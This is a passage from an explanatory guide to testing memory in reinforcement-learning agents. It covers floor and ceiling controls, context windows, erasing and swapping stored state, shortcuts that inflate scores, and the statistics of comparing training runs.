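6. Freeze the trained agent. Then erase its stored state after the cue has passed, or swap in the state from an episode with a different cue.

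### The gap between floor and ceiling

Tao and colleagues chose the tasks for POBAX, their 2025 benchmark, by the size of this gap. They call a task memory-improvable if an agent with more information about the state outscores one with less, and the agents are otherwise roughly equal. An agent that uses memory well should close the gap, so it helps to express its score $S$ as a share of it:

$$\frac{S - S_{\text{floor}}}{S_{\text{ceiling}} - S_{\text{floor}}}$$

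In POBAX's T-Maze, the correct goal gives a reward of 4 and the wrong one gives −0.1. Ignoring discounting, an agent that guesses averages 1.95, and one that can see the cue throughout averages 4. An agent that averages 3.2 has closed 61% of the gap between them and turns the correct way about 80% of the time.

Ensuring that the agents differ only in the information they receive is hard. On simulated robots with hidden positions or velocities, Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents with partial information often beat memoryless agents that saw everything. Missing information can't be an advantage, so the recurrent network must have suited these tasks for some other reason. A memoryless agent's score with the full state would therefore be too low to serve as the ceiling on these tasks. For RockSample and the two robot tasks of this kind that they kept, they gave the full-state agent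 a recurrent network as well.

Ordinary training settings can also hide the gap. In one maze, agents generally learned better from 256 parallel copies of the environment than from 64, with the same total experience. Wider networks also helped on one of the robot tasks. Tao and colleagues fixed such settings for each task and tuned the rest separately for each agent. In the T-Maze, they tried 24 combinations of two settings for most agents, with five training runs each. They then trained each agent 30 more times with its best combination and reported the average with a 95% interval. The new runs matter because the best score in a search is usually partly due to luck.

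Eleven settings passed:

| Task | What the ordinary agent can't see | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, 10-step corridor | The cue, after the first step | Agent that always sees the cue |
| RockSample, two sizes | Earlier readings of the rocks | Agent that sees the latest reading for each rock |
| Battleship, 10 by 10 | The chart of earlier shots | Calculated score of an optimal strategy |
| Walker and HalfCheetah, velocities only | Positions | Agent that sees positions too |
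| Two mazes | Everything beyond a few cells ahead | Agent that sees the whole map |
| Ant and HalfCheetah, single images | Velocities and covered limbs | Agent that reads positions and velocities as numbers |
| Crafter without the inventory | What the player carries, and distant places | Transformer agent that also sees the inventory |

The researchers tested three agents with memory on these tasks: a GRU, the same network with an added training signal for partial observability, and a Transformer-XL. All three scored above the floor and below the ceiling. A third maze was too hard for any of them to explore, so it isn't in the benchmark.

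The gap between the floor and ceiling agents can reflect more than memory. In the two image-based robot tasks, the floor agent sees a 32-by-32-pixel image while the ceiling agent reads 18 or 27 numbers, so part of the gap comes from the difficulty of interpreting images. The agents with memory also received their previous action as an input, which the memoryless agent apparently got only in Battleship. In a task where the last action reveals the answer, that input alone could raise an agent's score above the floor, so the memoryless control should get it too.

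### Setting the delay against the window

A test measures a different kind of memory once the delay is long enough for the cue to leave the agent's context window. Cherepanov and colleagues call recall short-term if the cue is still inside the window of $K$ steps when the agent needs it, meaning that the correlation horizon $\xi$ is at most $K$, and long-term if $\xi$ is greater than $K$. A 30-step corridor therefore tests short-term memory in an agent with a 50-step window and long-term memory in an agent with a 10-step window.

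A test of long-term memory alone needs a window shorter than every horizon in the task:

$$K \le \bar K = \min_n \xi_n - 1$$

With a longer window, at least some of the recall is short-term. A recurrent network takes in one step at a time, so its window is $K = 1$ and all its recall counts as long-term. The rule doesn't predict how far back such a network can remember, so experimenters have to vary the delay to find out.

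Cherepanov and colleagues show that varying the corridor length in MiniGrid-Memory can make an agent's memory seem longer than it is. In this task, the agent sees an object, walks down a corridor and turns towards the matching object. They gave a transformer agent a window of either 22 or 14 steps. When the corridor's length varied, with horizons from 7 to 22, the agent did well with both windows. When every corridor had a horizon of 22, the agent with the 14-step window failed, so its success in the varied corridors was not evidence that it could remember beyond 14 steps.

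The varied corridors hid the failure because many were short. If all horizons from 7 to 22 steps were equally common, half of the episodes would fit inside a 14-step window. An agent that recalled the object in those episodes and guessed in the others would succeed 75% of the time. Reporting success separately for each length would have revealed the problem without a second experiment.

Tests at the training length alone can also rank agents wrongly. In the same work, a transformer and an LSTM learned the T-Maze by imitating recorded episodes. When both were trained and tested on 300-step corridors, the transformer was always right and the LSTM was right 87% of the time. The transformer was also easier to train on longer corridors, still doing well at 600 and 900 steps while the LSTM's accuracy fell sharply. However, the transformer could not remember anything from outside its context window,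 so it failed whenever a test corridor was longer than that window. An LSTM trained on shorter corridors could still remember the cue in corridors much longer than those it had trained on.

### Erasing and swapping the stored state

An agent's score shows only that memory could explain the result, so researchers can change the trained agent's stored state to check whether its decisions depend on that state.

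Wang, Xue and colleagues tested whether Recurrent Summary Memory, the agent that compresses everything except its most recent steps into four vectors, used its summary. In a T-Maze with a 128-cell corridor, the intact agent always turned the correct way. When they reset the summary every 32 steps, its score fell to that of an agent that always turns the same way. A separate agent trained without a lasting summary was correct 51.4% of the time.

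Erasing tends to exaggerate how much a memory contributes, because an agent that trained with a memory hasn't learned to manage without one. In the card-counting task, the agent did much worse with its summary cleared than an agent that had never had one. In *MemJev* (2026), a model with a recurrent visual memory learns to choose subgoals for a robot policy. The full model succeeded in 57.3% of test episodes. Clearing its state at every decision, so that it had only the last eight frames, cut this to 26.8%. A model trained without the memory reached 38.2%. Erasing the memory therefore lowered the success rate by 30.5 percentage points, although training with it had raised the rate by only 19.1.

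Erasing an agent's memory can leave the network in a state that never occurred in training, so its score may drop only because the state is unfamiliar. Swapping in the memory state from another real episode avoids this problem. If an agent saw a red light, receives the state of an agent that saw a blue one and then picks the blue door, its choice must depend on what the state contains. Wang, Xue and colleagues swapped an agent's memory summaries between dark rooms with keys in different places. On its next attempt, the agent tended to go first to where the key had been in the other room.

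The clearest results come from Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*. In one of their tasks, a robot arm picks up a block from a tray and must later return it to the same tray. Partway through, they replaced the stored history of two robot policies, Mem-0 and BridgeVLA++. As a control, they first put each policy's own history back, and Mem-0 succeeded in 47 of 48 trials and BridgeVLA++ in all 48. When they used a history that pointed to another tray, each policy went to that tray and failed in all 48 trials.

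The same work shows why a change in behaviour isn't enough evidence that an agent used its memory. Zhang and colleagues built pairs of histories that ended in the same current input but called for different choices, then ran Mem-0 on both with the same random numbers. In the block-returning task, its movements differed within all 64 pairs, but it headed for the correct tray in only 73% of trials and was correct in all six trials for only 20 pairs. Its errors were concentrated on one of the four trays, for which it was correct in 12% of trials, compared with at least 86% for each of the others. Yet it had completed all 20 ordinary episodes of this task, perhaps because a robot can correct an early wrong move later in the episode. In a block-swapping task, different histories changed its movements in all 24 pairs but never its choice of tray, so a test that measured only changes in movement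 would have counted this as use of memory.

Decoding a cue from the stored state doesn't show that the agent uses it either. In *T4CT* (2026), a simple classifier used two robot policies' internal features to identify which of five colours the robot had seen, with at least 97% accuracy. Because a policy could carry this information without using it, *T4CT* also tests what happens when memories are swapped. At 78 moments when all five coloured cubes are in view, it runs each policy with its own memory and with memories from four episodes that had the other colours. A policy that ignored its memory would reach for the cued cube one time in five.

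The same checks can be applied to language-model agents that keep notes in files. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes four environments in which agents continued from saved files after losing their earlier context. Blanking the files lowered average success by 14.1 percentage points, and replacing them with files from another task in the same environment lowered it by 11.5. On average, agents did slightly better with another task's notes than with none, so some of the notes' contents may have been useful for any task in that environment.

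### When success misleads

Some agents store the cue outside themselves. Suppose a corridor is two cells wide and the agent can see which side it is on. It can walk on the left after a red light and on the right after a blue one, then choose a door based on its position. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019), agents without a recurrent state used their own movements to time an interval, while recurrent agents counted the steps in their LSTM. The last action can serve the same purpose, as in Repeat First, where an agent only has to keep repeating its first answer.

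The memoryless control detects such leaks, but only if researchers train it instead of assuming that it would score at chance. If it scores above chance, either the current observation reveals the answer or the cue isn't evenly balanced. For example, if the left door is correct in 70% of episodes, an agent that always goes left scores 70%.

An agent's total reward can rise while its recall stays near chance. In Passive Visual Match, transformer agents collected more apples but picked the matching square hardly more often than by guessing. In Montezuma's Revenge, a scoring bug can produce an enormous score on a single level. Researchers should therefore report how often the agent correctly makes the choice that depends on the cue, separately from its reward.

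A delay that never changes offers another shortcut, because networks can learn to keep time. *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025) studies agents whose only task is to mark a fixed interval of two to five video frames. If a light always came on 40 steps ago, an agent can learn to look up whatever happened 40 steps ago without learning to recognise which event matters. It still needs memory to report whether the light was red or blue, since timing alone can't reveal that. This shortcut probably helped Fast and Forgetful Memory in the Endless T-Maze when the corridors had a fixed length. A sound test varies the delay and, if it is meant to measure long-term memory, keeps even the shortest delay longer than the window.

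### When failure misleads

If the agent that sees the full state also fails, forgetting can't be the main problem. The agent may never have found the reward, or may not be able to steer, aim or grasp well enough to earn it. POBAX's third maze would have been a poor memory test for this reason.

Poor tuning can hide the benefit of memory. Tao and colleagues point out that memory didn't seem to help in games such as Battleship in the original POPGym results, but it did in their own experiments. They attribute the difference to tuning, since many earlier comparisons left PPO at its default settings. The two versions of the game also differ in some details, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

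Comparing an agent with a full-state control doesn't show whether the agent forgot the cue or never went to see it. In the Active T-Maze, an agent that can see the rewarded goal from the start doesn't need to walk to the cue, so it can succeed where the ordinary agent fails, even if the ordinary agent's memory is good enough. Testing the ordinary agent at the same delay on the Passive T-Maze, where the cue is visible at the start, shows whether memory was the problem.

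### A test worked through with numbers

Suppose an agent sees a red or blue light, walks 40 steps and chooses between two doors. Guessing is right half the time. In a longer version, the agent does this five times with a new light each time, and an episode succeeds only if all five choices are right. Guessing then succeeds with probability $0.5^5 \approx 0.03$.

If an agent with success rate $p$ plays $N$ independent episodes, the standard error of its measured rate is

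$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and 100 episodes, the standard error is 0.05. An agent that gets 58 out of 100 right is 1.6 standard errors above chance, and guessing does at least that well about 7% of the time. A researcher who tests a guessing agent at ten different delays has an even chance of seeing at least one score that high.

In the five-choice version, 12 successes out of 100 would be much stronger evidence that the agent used its memory, because guessing would produce at least that many in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tests. It still wouldn't show that the agent recalls well, because an agent with an independent 65% chance of being right at each pair of doors succeeds in about 12% of episodes.

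These calculations apply to one trained agent. To judge a method, the researcher has to train several agents from different random starting weights, because some may learn the task and others may not. Suppose five training runs produce agents that get 100, 98, 97, 52 and 49 out of 100 right. The average is 79%. Treating the results as 500 independent episodes gives a standard error of 0.018, but the spread between the five runs gives 0.12, more than six times as much. With $R$ runs and $E$ test episodes for each,

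$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{R} + \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{R\,E}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the agents' true success rates, here about 0.26, and the bar means an average over the agents. Extra episodes shrink only the second term, which is already tiny:

| Training runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.12 |
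| 20 | 25 | 500 | 0.06 |

The average of 79% also doesn't describe any of the five agents, since three clearly recall the light and two are guessing. One of the good runs is enough to show that this kind of network can learn to recall, but three successes out of five leave a lot of doubt about how reliably it learns, which only more training runs can reduce.

Studies differ in how many agents they train and how many episodes they test each one on. Cherepanov and colleagues trained three agents per experiment and tested each on 100 episodes. In the one-bit recall test, Wang, He and Jin trained five agents per delay and tested each on ten episodes. An agent that is right 80% of the time gets ten out of ten about once in nine tests, so a perfect score from one agent is weak evidence of reliable recall, but perfect scores from all five are convincing. Repeated trials from the same starting situation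 aren't independent. Mem-0's 48 trials with replaced histories came from only 12 pairs of episodes, so Zhang and colleagues base their intervals on the pairs.

An evaluation also has to count runs that break down. In Passive Visual Match with a memory length of 1,000, about 30% of the LSTM runs stopped with numerical errors. Ni and colleagues left these runs out of their plots, so the LSTM's average at that length covers only the remaining runs.

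To finish the invented test, the researcher changes the stored state of the three agents that learned the task when they are halfway down the corridor. If the agents rely on that state, erasing it should lower their score to about 50%. Replacing it with the state from an episode with the other light should lower their score to nearly 0%, because they would choose the wrong door almost every time. Confusion is unlikely to explain a score far below chance, since it would only make the agents guess.

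| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The memoryless agent beats chance | The answer leaks through the observation, or the cue is unbalanced |
| The full-state agent fails | The problem is exploration, control or tuning |
| The memoryless and full-state agents both do well | The task needs no memory |
| The tested agent stays at the floor, and the full-state agent does well | The agent didn't learn to store, use or look for the cue |
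| The score drops once the delay exceeds the window | The agent recalls only what is in its window |
| Erasing the state lowers the score | The agent depends on the state, though not necessarily on the cue |
| After a swap, the agent follows the other episode's cue | The agent uses the remembered cue |
| Some runs are near perfect and others at chance | The network can learn to recall, but training is unreliable |
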